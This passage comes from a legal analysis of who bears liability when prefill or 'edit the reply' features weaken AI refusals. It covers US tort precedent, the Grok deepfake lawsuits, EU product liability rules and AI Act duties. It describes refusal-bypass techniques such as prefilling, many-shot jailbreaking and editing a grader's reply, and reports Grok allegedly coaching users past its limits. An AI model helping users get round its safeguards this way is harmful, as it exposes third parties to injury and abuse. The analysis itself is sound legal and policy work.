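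*Cox* and *Taamneh* matter more if the stranger claims that the company aided and abetted the user. *Taamneh* is the more useful precedent because it drew on general tort principles and concerned physical violence. But it interpreted a federal statute, so it doesn't bind state courts applying their own law. Companies would argue that their models, like Twitter's software, treat every customer alike. The comparison is imperfect because a model can write the instructions itself for one person who asked for them, whereas Twitter passed along what terrorists had written.

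It is also unclear whether a company knows something that only its software has processed. In *Bouck*, Meta said it had reviewed the fraudulent ads automatically, and Judge Seeborg answered that choosing to use software didn't let Meta claim ignorance. Goldman's blog criticizes him for treating a difficult problem superficially. If other judges agree with Seeborg, and a company's classifier flags a conversation but lets it continue, the flag could become evidence against the company.

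### Two versions of the writing app

Suppose one company sells an "edit the reply and continue" button as a drafting tool, and another sells the same button with the slogan "Make the AI write what it refuses to write".

| Claim | Drafting tool | Advertised as a way round refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to users' copyright infringement | Likely to fail after *Cox* | Stronger if the advertising encourages copying |
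| Aiding and abetting an injury | Likely to fail, even if the company knew that some users misused the button | Possible if the advertising encouraged the kind of wrong that followed |
| Negligence or defective design | Possible | Stronger, because the company plainly foresaw the misuse |
| Section 230 defence | Doubtful for the model's words | Doubtful for the same reason |

The first company has the stronger defense against a claim that it helped the user do wrong. Its button has thousands of harmless uses, so the button isn't tailored to wrongdoing, and the company's marketing doesn't encourage wrongdoing. If courts follow what the Supreme Court said about filters in *Grokster*, leaving out a classifier wouldn't prove intent by itself, though the omission could still be negligent.

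The second company's slogan doesn't settle the matter, because models also refuse harmless requests, and a novelist writing a menacing villain may want a way around those refusals too. Using the slogan in a magazine for crime writers would suggest a different purpose from using it on a forum where people ask how to make explosives. The Supreme Court ruled against Grokster partly because of whom it advertised to, so a plaintiff would want the second company's customer lists and internal emails to help show whom it was trying to attract.

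The model provider isn't responsible for the second company's slogan just because its API made the button possible. A plaintiff would look for evidence of encouragement in the provider's own documents, and would certainly show a jury Anthropic's remark about developers using prefills to avoid "unnecessary" refusals. But the word "unnecessary" helps Anthropic, because it suggests that the developers were correcting excessive caution. If the provider learned how the second company was advertising and kept selling it access, *Cox* suggests that the provider still wouldn't have contributed to copyright infringement, but an injured third party could argue that continuing to sell access was careless.

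### Grok's image editor

The lawsuits over Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, are largely about its interface. A user could tag Grok under someone else's photo, ask it to alter the picture and have the result posted publicly in reply. Plaintiffs say people soon gave it instructions like "Remove her clothes". X opened image generation to all users in December 2025, and Grok's maker, xAI, restricted it again on 8 January 2026, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Grok posted roughly 3 million sexualized images around the New Year, including 23,000 showing children, according to an estimate cited in later lawsuits.

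X could probably have used Section 230 against a claim for damages if somebody had made such an image with other software and uploaded it, but here the company's own model made the image. The law professor Ari Waldman told Axios, in *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026), that immunity "does not automatically apply" in that situation. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, made the same argument when she sued xAI in January, and also called Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to The Verge. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, saying its terms of service required her to bring the case there. That suit was still pending in August, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

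Three of the four plaintiffs in a proposed class action in San José posted ordinary photos on X and found altered versions within days. The fourth, who isn't alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child. Her position is closest to that of the stranger in the writing-app example, because she had no dealings with the company whose product was used against her. In late September, the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling didn't decide whether xAI is liable for the images.

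On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. Both states accuse the companies of deceiving consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice in itself. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that both cases were unresolved on 2 December. Oregon's law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia's allows up to $2,500, so the total could depend heavily on how the courts count violations.

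The states are using the companies' marketing in two ways. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the companies removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The news site The Record (2026) reports that the companies also allegedly told the public they had a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. The "spicy mode" advertising is evidence of what the companies wanted users to do, while the "zero tolerance" statement supports a claim of deception even if nobody can prove that the companies wanted the abuse.

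Section 230 can sometimes defeat a claim about false promises of safety. In September, a California federal judge used it to dismiss a suit that accused Google of advertising its app store as safe while it carried scam apps, though the judge allowed the suit to be refiled (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The states have a stronger argument on this point because Grok itself made the images, while other people made the scam apps. The Yolo case also helps the states, because the Ninth Circuit barred users' product claims but let them sue over the company's promise to unmask and ban bullies.

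SpaceX responds that users deliberately circumvented its safeguards. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI made the same argument in court in July, when it brought its first suit of this kind against a user, a South Carolina man accused of making child abuse images with Grok. The argument has some merit. The internet law specialist Jess Miers told Reason that it's hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately circumvents them. But the argument depends on the safeguards being reasonable, and it is much weaker if the company supplied the means of circumventing them. The states allege that Grok even told users how to avoid its limits.

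A Minnesota law bans "nudification" tools directly, which avoids any argument about whether a general-purpose product was defective. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticizes the law for covering much more than apps built for that purpose. xAI asked a federal judge to block the law and lost in September, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

In another California class action, filed in March, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) sued xAI on behalf of three people whose photos had been turned into child abuse images. The firm challenged both xAI's own product and its licensing of its model to other companies' apps. It later added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the company had released open-weight image models without adequate safeguards and that "nudify" apps were built on them. A nudify app comes very close to being a service tailored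 to wrongdoing, but the models behind it have many other uses. Stability AI can therefore make the argument that Sony used successfully to defend its video recorder, and the plaintiffs will need to show that the company was at fault in how it trained or released the models.

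## How will the new European product liability rules divide the loss?

From 9 December 2026, the injured stranger in the writing-app example should have an easier claim in the European Union than in the United States. The new European rules treat software as a product, and the user's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what a company owes. If the app company and the model provider are both liable, the stranger can collect full compensation from either of them. The rules don't set how much each company finally pays, which depends on national law, the companies' contract and whether the app company has any money. The hardest question is whether the model provider is liable at all, which depends mostly on whether the fault lay in the model or in the button.

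### When and where the rules apply

The rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must change their own laws to comply by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three countries that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, so at least four of the 27 member states are ready. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

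If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive itself against a company, because a directive binds states, not private parties. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

The new law covers only products that reach the EU market, or go into service, after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither the old directive nor the new one covered products launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

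The start date matters for prefill because Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepts prefills, came out before it, in October 2025. A claim against Anthropic over that model would probably fall under the old law, and lawyers disagreed about whether that law covered software. An update brings an older product under the new rules only if it changes the product substantially. A customer who signs up in 2027 might argue that the access they bought is a new product, and the directive doesn't directly settle whether it is.

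In this simplified example, the app and its model both come out in January 2027, and the provider still accepts prefills, as DeepSeek and Mistral have done.

### The app as a product and the model as a component

Under Article 4 of the agreed text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product. According to the recitals, introductory explanations that guide courts without binding them, this includes AI systems and applies even when customers reach the software through the cloud or rent it as a service.

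This defeats the American argument that API access is a service. Even if a court called the API a service, it would probably be a "related service", meaning a digital service that another product needs to perform one of its functions. Article 4 treats related services as components, along with any other item built into a product or connected to it. The app can't continue a reply without the model, so the model is a component of the app whether it is classed as a related service or as an item connected to the app.

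Defendants have a better argument that the harm came from information, which the recitals exclude from the rules, along with the content of e-books and media files. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The app company would say that the stranger's case is the same, since somebody followed instructions on a screen.

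The stranger can answer that a columnist wrote the horseradish tip, whereas the app produced its instructions by running. The recital that excludes information also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a later one holds manufacturers liable for the unexpected behaviour of products they designed to be capable of it. If text never counted as a defect, an AI system that only writes text could almost never be defective, which would be strange under a law that names AI systems. The stranger probably has the stronger argument, but a national court may still refer the question to the Court of Justice.

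### Which harms count

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies.

The stranger's physical injury qualifies easily, but harm to computers is more complicated. Suppose the user got working malware from the app, and it ruined a freelance photographer's laptop and the files on it. The laptop counts even if the photographer used it at home and for work, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. The files count only if they had no professional use. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) draws this distinction from the different wording of the two exclusions.

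Under the directive, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability on their own. The directive therefore doesn't help a provider whose model a competitor has copied, whether or not the competitor used logprobs. The victim of a sexualised AI image would need to show more than the invasion of privacy, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

People with these other losses can still use national law, including negligence. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about topics including the gaps this left. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers had since split over whether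 to bring such rules back.

### How safe the app has to be

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the general public may expect, so the stranger's safety counts as well as the novelist's. The stranger doesn't have to identify a reasonable alternative design, as plaintiffs do in many American states. But a court would want to know whether the company could have used a classifier.

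Courts also consider how people will foreseeably use the product. According to the recitals, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by inattentive machine operators or children. Someone who deliberately extracts dangerous instructions is unlike either example. Defendants will quote another recital, about obvious malfunctions, which connects foreseeable use with "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

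But the recitals also discuss someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness, which can make the product defective even though that person is usually breaking the law too. A button that defeats refusals looks a lot like such a weakness. As in America, a provider that trained its model to refuse these requests would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable.

A warning helps a company less under these rules than in America. Courts consider it as part of how the company presented the product, but a warning can't make a defective product safe, so the app company would gain little from a notice that edited replies may get round the model's safeguards.

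If the app company adds a classifier in June 2027, or the provider stops accepting prefills on its next model, Article 7(3) prevents the stranger from proving a defect just by pointing to that improvement. According to the recitals, the rule is meant to support consumer choice and innovation.

The rule applies only when the better version is the "sole reason" for finding a defect. A court may still weigh the change together with other evidence, such as fifty ignored complaints or a test in which the model refused far less often after the user's edit. Article 7(2) lists a company's own safety interventions among the circumstances to consider. American companies have better protection, because Rule 407 often keeps evidence of a fix made after the injury from the jury.

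A successful claim could also help later claimants, because a court may find a product defective if it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. The recitals seem to be written with medical devices in mind, but the idea suits software well, since every user of a given version gets the same interface.

### Who is liable

Article 8 makes the app company liable as the app's manufacturer. The company would still count as the manufacturer if it had only put its name on software written by another firm.

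The model provider is also liable if its model is defective, that defect made the app defective, and the model became part of the app within the "manufacturer's control". The manufacturer here is the app company, and the last condition is met because it wrote the code that calls the API. It doesn't matter whether the provider knew about the button or approved of it.

If the provider is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. When neither exists, the directive makes the fulfilment service provider liable, which must handle at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. Nobody does that for an API, so an injured person might have to sue a Chinese or American provider directly and try to enforce the judgment abroad.

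A cloud platform that hosts a closed model will often be a distributor. It is liable only if the stranger can't identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the platform to name one, and gets no answer within a month. The platform can also avoid liability by naming, within that month, the distributor that supplied it. A platform that sells the model under its own brand is in a much worse position because it counts as a manufacturer.

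The user who asked for the instructions isn't liable under the directive, which covers only businesses in the supply chain. The stranger can sue the user under ordinary national law.

### Did the provider consent to the button?

Control also matters when a defect appears after a product has left its manufacturer. The manufacturer normally isn't responsible for such a defect, unless it came from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) defines control to include modifications by other people that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

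The provider would therefore want to show that the app company modified the model by letting the public write the model's answers, and that the provider never agreed to this.

Product safety law may set its own threshold for a substantial modification. Where it doesn't, two conditions apply:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
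- The change creates a new hazard, alters the existing one or increases the risk.

The provider can make a decent case on both. It documented prefill so that programmers could get clean data. The app company gave the option to anonymous members of the public, through a text box with no classifier, which changed who used it and what for. Under a recital that helps the provider on consent, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of a component "merely by providing for the technical possibility", by recommending certain brands or by failing to prohibit something. An API option is a technical possibility, and the provider could argue that it offered nothing more.

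The stranger would reply that the app company changed nothing in the model. It sent an ordinary request, in the documented format, to the same model that every other customer uses. Driving a car at its advertised top speed doesn't modify the car. The provider also published instructions, sold access to companies that build products for the public, and charged for every reply the button produced, which is more than leaving a possibility open. The recital also concerns connecting components rather than modifying products.

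The risk assessment gives providers an incentive not to look for risks. A provider that wrote down in 2026 that apps might expose prefill to the public can't later call this unforeseen, while a provider that never considered it has a stronger case for saying so. A court could avoid rewarding carelessness by asking what a competent assessment would have covered, but the definition refers to the manufacturer's own assessment.

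Consent should mean agreement to something fairly specific, though the stranger might like it to be broader. The Apache licence, for example, lets anyone modify a model released under it. If such a general permission were consent, the developer of an open-weight model would legally control every "uncensored" version that anybody made from it, which is absurd. A provider has consented to a button that lets users edit a reply and continue if its guide recommends that feature, but probably not if the guide only explains how to get JSON.

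On balance, though, the button counts as a use of the model rather than a modification of it, so the provider's argument fails whether or not it consented. Even if the argument succeeded, it would help the provider little. The model was already weak against prefills when it was released, so the weakness isn't a later defect. A closed model also stays within its provider's control for as long as the provider can update it. Article 4(5) lists that ability alongside consent without an "and" or an "or" between them, but according to the recitals, the ability to supply updates is enough by itself.

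### What if the provider forbids it?

Suppose the provider's terms say that customers must not let end users write any part of the model's answer, and the app company lets them anyway. The provider clearly hasn't consented, but under Article 15 no contract can limit or exclude its liability to the stranger, so the ban isn't a defence in itself. It helps indirectly, because a court is more likely to blame the app's design if the app company ignored a clear instruction, and the provider then has a stronger claim to recover from the app company what it paid.

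The ban would help the provider less if the API still accepted the forbidden requests. People often do what a contract forbids, so a prohibited use can still be foreseeable. The provider of a closed model can also usually reject prefills altogether.

The app company is in a better position if its app has no such button but a user installs another developer's browser extension that adds one. The recital about technical possibility fits this case almost exactly. The app company didn't consent to the extension merely because its app could work with the extension or because its terms didn't mention it. The stranger could still sue the extension's developer if the extension was a defective product.

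### What if a host serves an open-weight model?

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a model and asks for nothing in return is exempt, and so are most non-profit organisations. Putting software in a public repository doesn't count as supplying it commercially unless the developer does so in the course of business. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does collecting personal data, unless the developer uses it only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

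A free release by a business is harder to classify. OpenAI charged nothing for its gpt-oss models, but elsewhere the directive treats free products as commercial when a company supplies them in the course of its business, for instance in a sponsoring campaign. Januschewsky, a software developer who runs a small business in Austria, suspects that the business setting matters more than the lack of a charge, but isn't sure.

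The exemption may also depend on the licence. The recitals describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy and change the software. A licence that prohibits bypassing safeguards arguably does not fit this description, so a developer who uses one to prevent misuse might lose the exemption.

If the developer is exempt, responsibility moves to the first business that builds the model into a commercial product. The recitals state that this business can be liable for a defect in the free software even though the software's developer is not. A host that sells access to an open-weight model is probably such a business, and so is the app company that buys from it. The fact that prefill comes with every open-weight model doesn't excuse the host, because the host chose to offer it on its own service and could have added a classifier.

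The host doesn't modify a model by passing prefills to it. But if the host retrains the model to refuse less and sells the result, the modification is plainly substantial, and the host becomes the manufacturer of the new version. It could then avoid liability only by proving that the defect was in a part of the model that the retraining hadn't affected, which would be very hard with a neural network.

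### Proving the case

The injured stranger has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, mostly from records the companies hold. Once the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Here the relevant evidence is the original reply, the user's edit, the continuation and the provider's own tests of how prefills affect refusals.

A court can also make a company compile the information it has into something readable, such as a timeline of the conversation. It is less clear whether a court could make the provider run new experiments on the model. If a defendant doesn't hand over what the court has ordered, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective.

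Courts will also presume a defect when a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. These rules may include duties under the EU's AI Act. Courts will presume a defect, too, when a product obviously malfunctions, and the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A model that continues text on request is working as designed, so the malfunction presumption probably won't help claimants.

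The presumption most useful to the stranger is in Article 10(4). If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the stranger needs to show only that the defect, or its link to the injury, is *likely*. Under the recitals, which mention machine learning, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works inside. Suppose the evidence makes it 65% probable that the button produced the dangerous answer. Courts in many member states require a high degree of probability and might reject the claim. Under Article 10(4), 65% might be enough, though the directive gives no figure.

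The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show, for example, that the model gave the same instructions without the edit.

The outcome could depend on the country. Finland and Sweden have proposed laws with a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, even though member states generally may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive. The stranger may also sue too late to test the model that caused the harm, because providers often retire models before the time to sue runs out. The stranger has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, usually up to a limit of ten years from the product's launch.

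### The provider's best defence

Article 11(1)(f) protects a component manufacturer from liability if it proves that the finished product was defective because of the finished product's own design. Most of the argument would be about this defence.

The provider would argue that thousands of other apps run on the same model without hurting anyone, while this one let anonymous users write the opening of a reply and didn't check what came next. The stranger would answer that a safeguard which fails after a few typed words is a fault in the model, and that every app with the same button would have it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the article doesn't cover cases where the model's design and the app's design are both at fault. The defence will nearly always succeed if partial blame on the app is enough, because exposing a control is always a design choice, but it will hardly ever succeed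 if the app must be entirely to blame.

A sensible court would look at the provider's documentation, as an American court would in a failure-to-warn claim. If the provider told developers to check the output of prefilled replies, the missing classifier is the app company's failure. If the provider never mentioned the risk, it shouldn't be able to shift the blame to the app company. The provider has the burden of proof, so it should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

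Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence won't work for a model released in 2027, because researchers have already published tests of prefill attacks. Finland doesn't plan to allow it at all.

The companies also can't reduce what they owe by blaming the user. Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. An American company might avoid liability entirely by arguing that the user's crime was a superseding cause. In Europe, the company can still deny that the button contributed, but if the button did contribute, the company is liable for the whole loss. The result may be different if the injured person made the edit, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the claimant was partly at fault.

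### A €1 million loss

Suppose the stranger's losses come to €1 million and a court finds both companies liable. Under Article 12, the stranger can collect the full amount from either. The company that pays then has a right of recourse against the other under Article 14, but national law decides each company's share. Assume a national court would put 70% on the app company and 30% on the provider.

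If the stranger collects from the provider, the provider can recover €700,000 from the app company. An indemnity in their contract could raise that to the whole €1 million. Article 15 doesn't prevent this, since it protects only the injured person.

If the app company is insolvent and can pay only €50,000, the provider still owes the stranger €1 million but can recover at most €50,000, however the national court or the contract divides the loss.

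| Situation | Stranger receives | App company finally pays | Provider finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both liable, app company solvent, no indemnity | €1,000,000 | €700,000 | €300,000 |
| Both liable, app company solvent, full indemnity | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| Both liable, app company has €50,000 | €1,000,000 | €50,000 | €950,000 |
| Only the app company liable, and solvent | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |
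| Only the app company liable, and it has €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €0 |

In the last row, the provider's component defence succeeds and the stranger is left €950,000 short. The defence matters most when the app company is too small to pay, because the stranger then bears the loss instead of the provider. If the app company can pay, a full indemnity would leave the provider in the same position as the defence would. Member states may set up compensation schemes for people in the stranger's position, but the directive doesn't require them to.

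The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree in advance not to seek recourse from that company over a defect in the software. A company generally counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A small company that supplies the editing button as a ready-made part for other people's apps could ask for such a promise. The rule doesn't help the writing-app company, because it is building a large provider's model into its own product.

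## What duties do AI safety laws put on model providers and on companies that build on them?

AI safety laws set duties that apply before anyone is hurt, and regulators enforce them. They don't compensate the injured stranger, who still depends on rules such as the European product liability directive. They place far more duties on the company that trained the model than on the writing-app company. In the European Union, the makers of the most capable models have to control certain large-scale risks, probably including risks from what their APIs let callers do. The app company takes on almost none of these duties by giving the public a prefill button. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't apply to it unless it has trained a very large model itself.

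### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. An AI system is the product that people use. A company that puts a model or system on the European market under its own name is the provider of that model or system.

Under the Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in the course of its work. The writing-app company is a provider, though much of the industry would call it a deployer. A publishing house that buys the app for its editors is a deployer, as is a novelist who uses it to write for a living, but someone who writes fiction as a hobby is neither a provider nor a deployer.

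| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53). Control systemic risks if the model is among the most capable (Article 55) |
| Writing-app company | Provider of an AI system | Tell users they are dealing with AI. Much heavier duties if the system is high-risk |
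| Publishing house using the app | Deployer | Few, unless the system is high-risk |
| Hobby novelist | None | None |

The Act has rules for importers and distributors, but it defines both in terms of AI systems, not models. A cloud platform that only hosts somebody else's model and sells access to it therefore has few duties of its own, even if it decides whether customers can use prefill.

### When a company takes over a provider's duties

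Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made. High-risk uses include hiring, marking students' work and deciding who gets credit. A company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

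An app for writing fiction isn't high-risk, so adding a button for editing the model's replies doesn't trigger Article 25. But if a school starts using the app to mark essays, it changes the app's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If pupils can still edit the model's reply, one of them could change its opening to "This essay deserves full marks because" and let the model finish. The school would have to protect the marks against this sort of manipulation. The app company would have to help by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

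The school wouldn't have to comply yet. The duties for uses such as marking were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products such as toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems made to produce child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing such material, so an image app needs those safeguards whether or not it is high-risk. The Act has no equivalent rule for an app that writes dangerous instructions.

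### What a model provider has to tell the companies that build on it

Article 53 is the most useful part of the Act for a small app company. It requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model enough information for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. An annex lists what the provider must include at a minimum, such as the acceptable use policy, the format of inputs and outputs, and the technical means of building the model into a product.

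The list doesn't mention refusals or ways around them. Still, a provider that knows its model refuses far less often after a prefill knows about a limitation that matters a great deal to a company about to add a prefill button to its product. The provider could describe how to send a prefill, leave out its effect on safety, and argue that it had covered every item, but that would be a poor reading of the article.

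Providers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with this duty. Signatories promise to answer requests for necessary information from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days. The app company could ask how often the model refuses dangerous requests with and without a prefill. If it thinks a provider is breaking the Act, it can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

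Free open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they are among the most capable. An app company using a small open-weight model may have to run its own tests.

### Does Article 55 cover the choice of API features?

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must test the model against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties.

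The article doesn't mention prefill or any other API feature. The closest provision is Measure 5.1 of the Code, which requires safety mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". An API is a way of distributing a model, so a provider whose API accepts prefills from anyone with an account has to expect attackers to use them. Refusals that work well in an ordinary chat may therefore not be enough.

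So the choice of API features seems to be part of the duty, though the measure doesn't tell a provider which features to offer. A provider could reject prefills, accept them only from vetted customers, or accept them from everybody and run a classifier on the output. The Code's examples of mitigations include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on API access. A provider that accepted prefills from the public and relied on refusals alone would have trouble meeting the duty.

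Signatories also have to test their models with methods that match what realistic attackers could do. Anthropic gives little weight to partial prefills when it scores models whose public API rejects them. This is consistent with the testing requirement, but it would be much harder to justify for a model that still accepts prefills. A provider that switched prefill on for an existing model might also have to revise the risk report it sends to the AI Office, because its original case for releasing the model may have assumed that callers couldn't write the start of an answer.

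Article 55 is limited to large-scale harm. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Instructions that help one person injure another may fall outside all four. Logprobs also hardly fit the measure, because they mainly help people copy a model through distillation. The Code's security rules cover theft of the model's parameters, which distillation doesn't reveal.

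### Who signed the Code, and what the AI Office can enforce

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 5.1. DeepSeek and Meta aren't on the list.

A company that hasn't signed must still obey Articles 53 and 55 and show by other means that it does. The AI Office couldn't accuse DeepSeek, which hasn't signed, of breaching Measure 5.1. But if one of DeepSeek's models is capable enough to fall under Article 55, the office could still ask how the company controls systemic risks while accepting prefills.

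Some companies that signed still accept prefills. Mistral does, and Anthropic does on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is weak evidence about what Measure 5.1 requires, because the measure applies only to models with systemic risk, and a small model may not be one.

The 2026 amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so it had no grace period.

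The AI Office can demand documents and get access to a model to test it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It could presumably use this power to make a provider add a classifier or stop accepting prefills. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office generally can't do the same to the writing-app company, because national authorities supervise most AI systems. The office does supervise systems such as ChatGPT, where one company made both the model and the product.

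### Why a prefill button doesn't make the app company a model provider

A company that changes someone else's model can become the provider of the changed version. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the company used more than a third as much computing power to modify the model as the original developer used to train it. If the company can't find out the original figure, and the original model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

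Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. The app company retrains the model on 10 million tokens of crime fiction to improve its villains. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The company would need to do more than a million times as much training to reach the threshold.

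The guidelines count only the computing power used to modify a model. When someone uses a prefill button, the model uses computing power to continue their text, but its parameters don't change. The button therefore counts as zero, however many people use it and however badly it weakens the model's refusals.

The threshold is a reasonable sign that a company has made the model much more capable, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company has made the model less safe, because removing refusals can take very little training. A host that retrained an open-weight model to answer everything would probably stay far below the threshold, even though European product liability law would treat the host as the manufacturer of the new version.

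Under the European Commission's guidelines, an app company can become a model's provider without training anything. This happens when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may use the model, but the app company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but companies have good reason to follow them because the Commission also enforces the rules.

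### Should the law regulate downstream developers directly?

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and another company can then undo that training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, considers what European and British policymakers could do about this.

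The paper defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's model through "fine-tuning, scaffolding, or other techniques". Scaffolding is software built around a model. The paper does not cover companies that use a model as it is for a particular purpose. The writing app is a borderline case because it leaves the model itself unchanged but wraps it in software that weakens its refusals. The paper's examples suggest that the app is covered, since they include many-shot jailbreaking as a way to compromise a model's safety features. In this attack, someone fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the model has already complied. The attack requires no further training of the model, and conversation editing makes it easy.

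Williams and colleagues set out three options:

| Option | What it could involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Testing modified models for new dangers, and reporting risks and incidents | There are a great many of them, and small ones may lack the money or the information to comply |
| Regulate the original developers | Requiring safeguards and limits on what others may modify | They can't foresee every modification, and may restrict too much |
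| Add no new regulation | Clarifying how tort law applies, or publishing voluntary guidance | May not reduce the risk enough |

One proposal is to start with voluntary guidance for both the original developers and the downstream developers who modify their models. Under this proposal, any regulation of the original developers should include some duty to reduce the risks from later modifications. Policymakers should also be ready to add narrow duties for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

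The second option looks better for prefill on a closed model than for modifications in general. The provider chose which features its API accepts, so it doesn't have to foresee what thousands of companies might invent. It can test each feature before release and switch it off later. The app company often can't run comparable tests, since it may not know how the model behaves without the provider's other safeguards.

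The option is much less effective for open-weight models, because the original developer can't control features that run on other people's computers. Any duty to check prefilled output would have to fall on the host or the app company, at least if it is above a certain size. The AI Act currently imposes no such duty for ordinary apps.

### The American state laws

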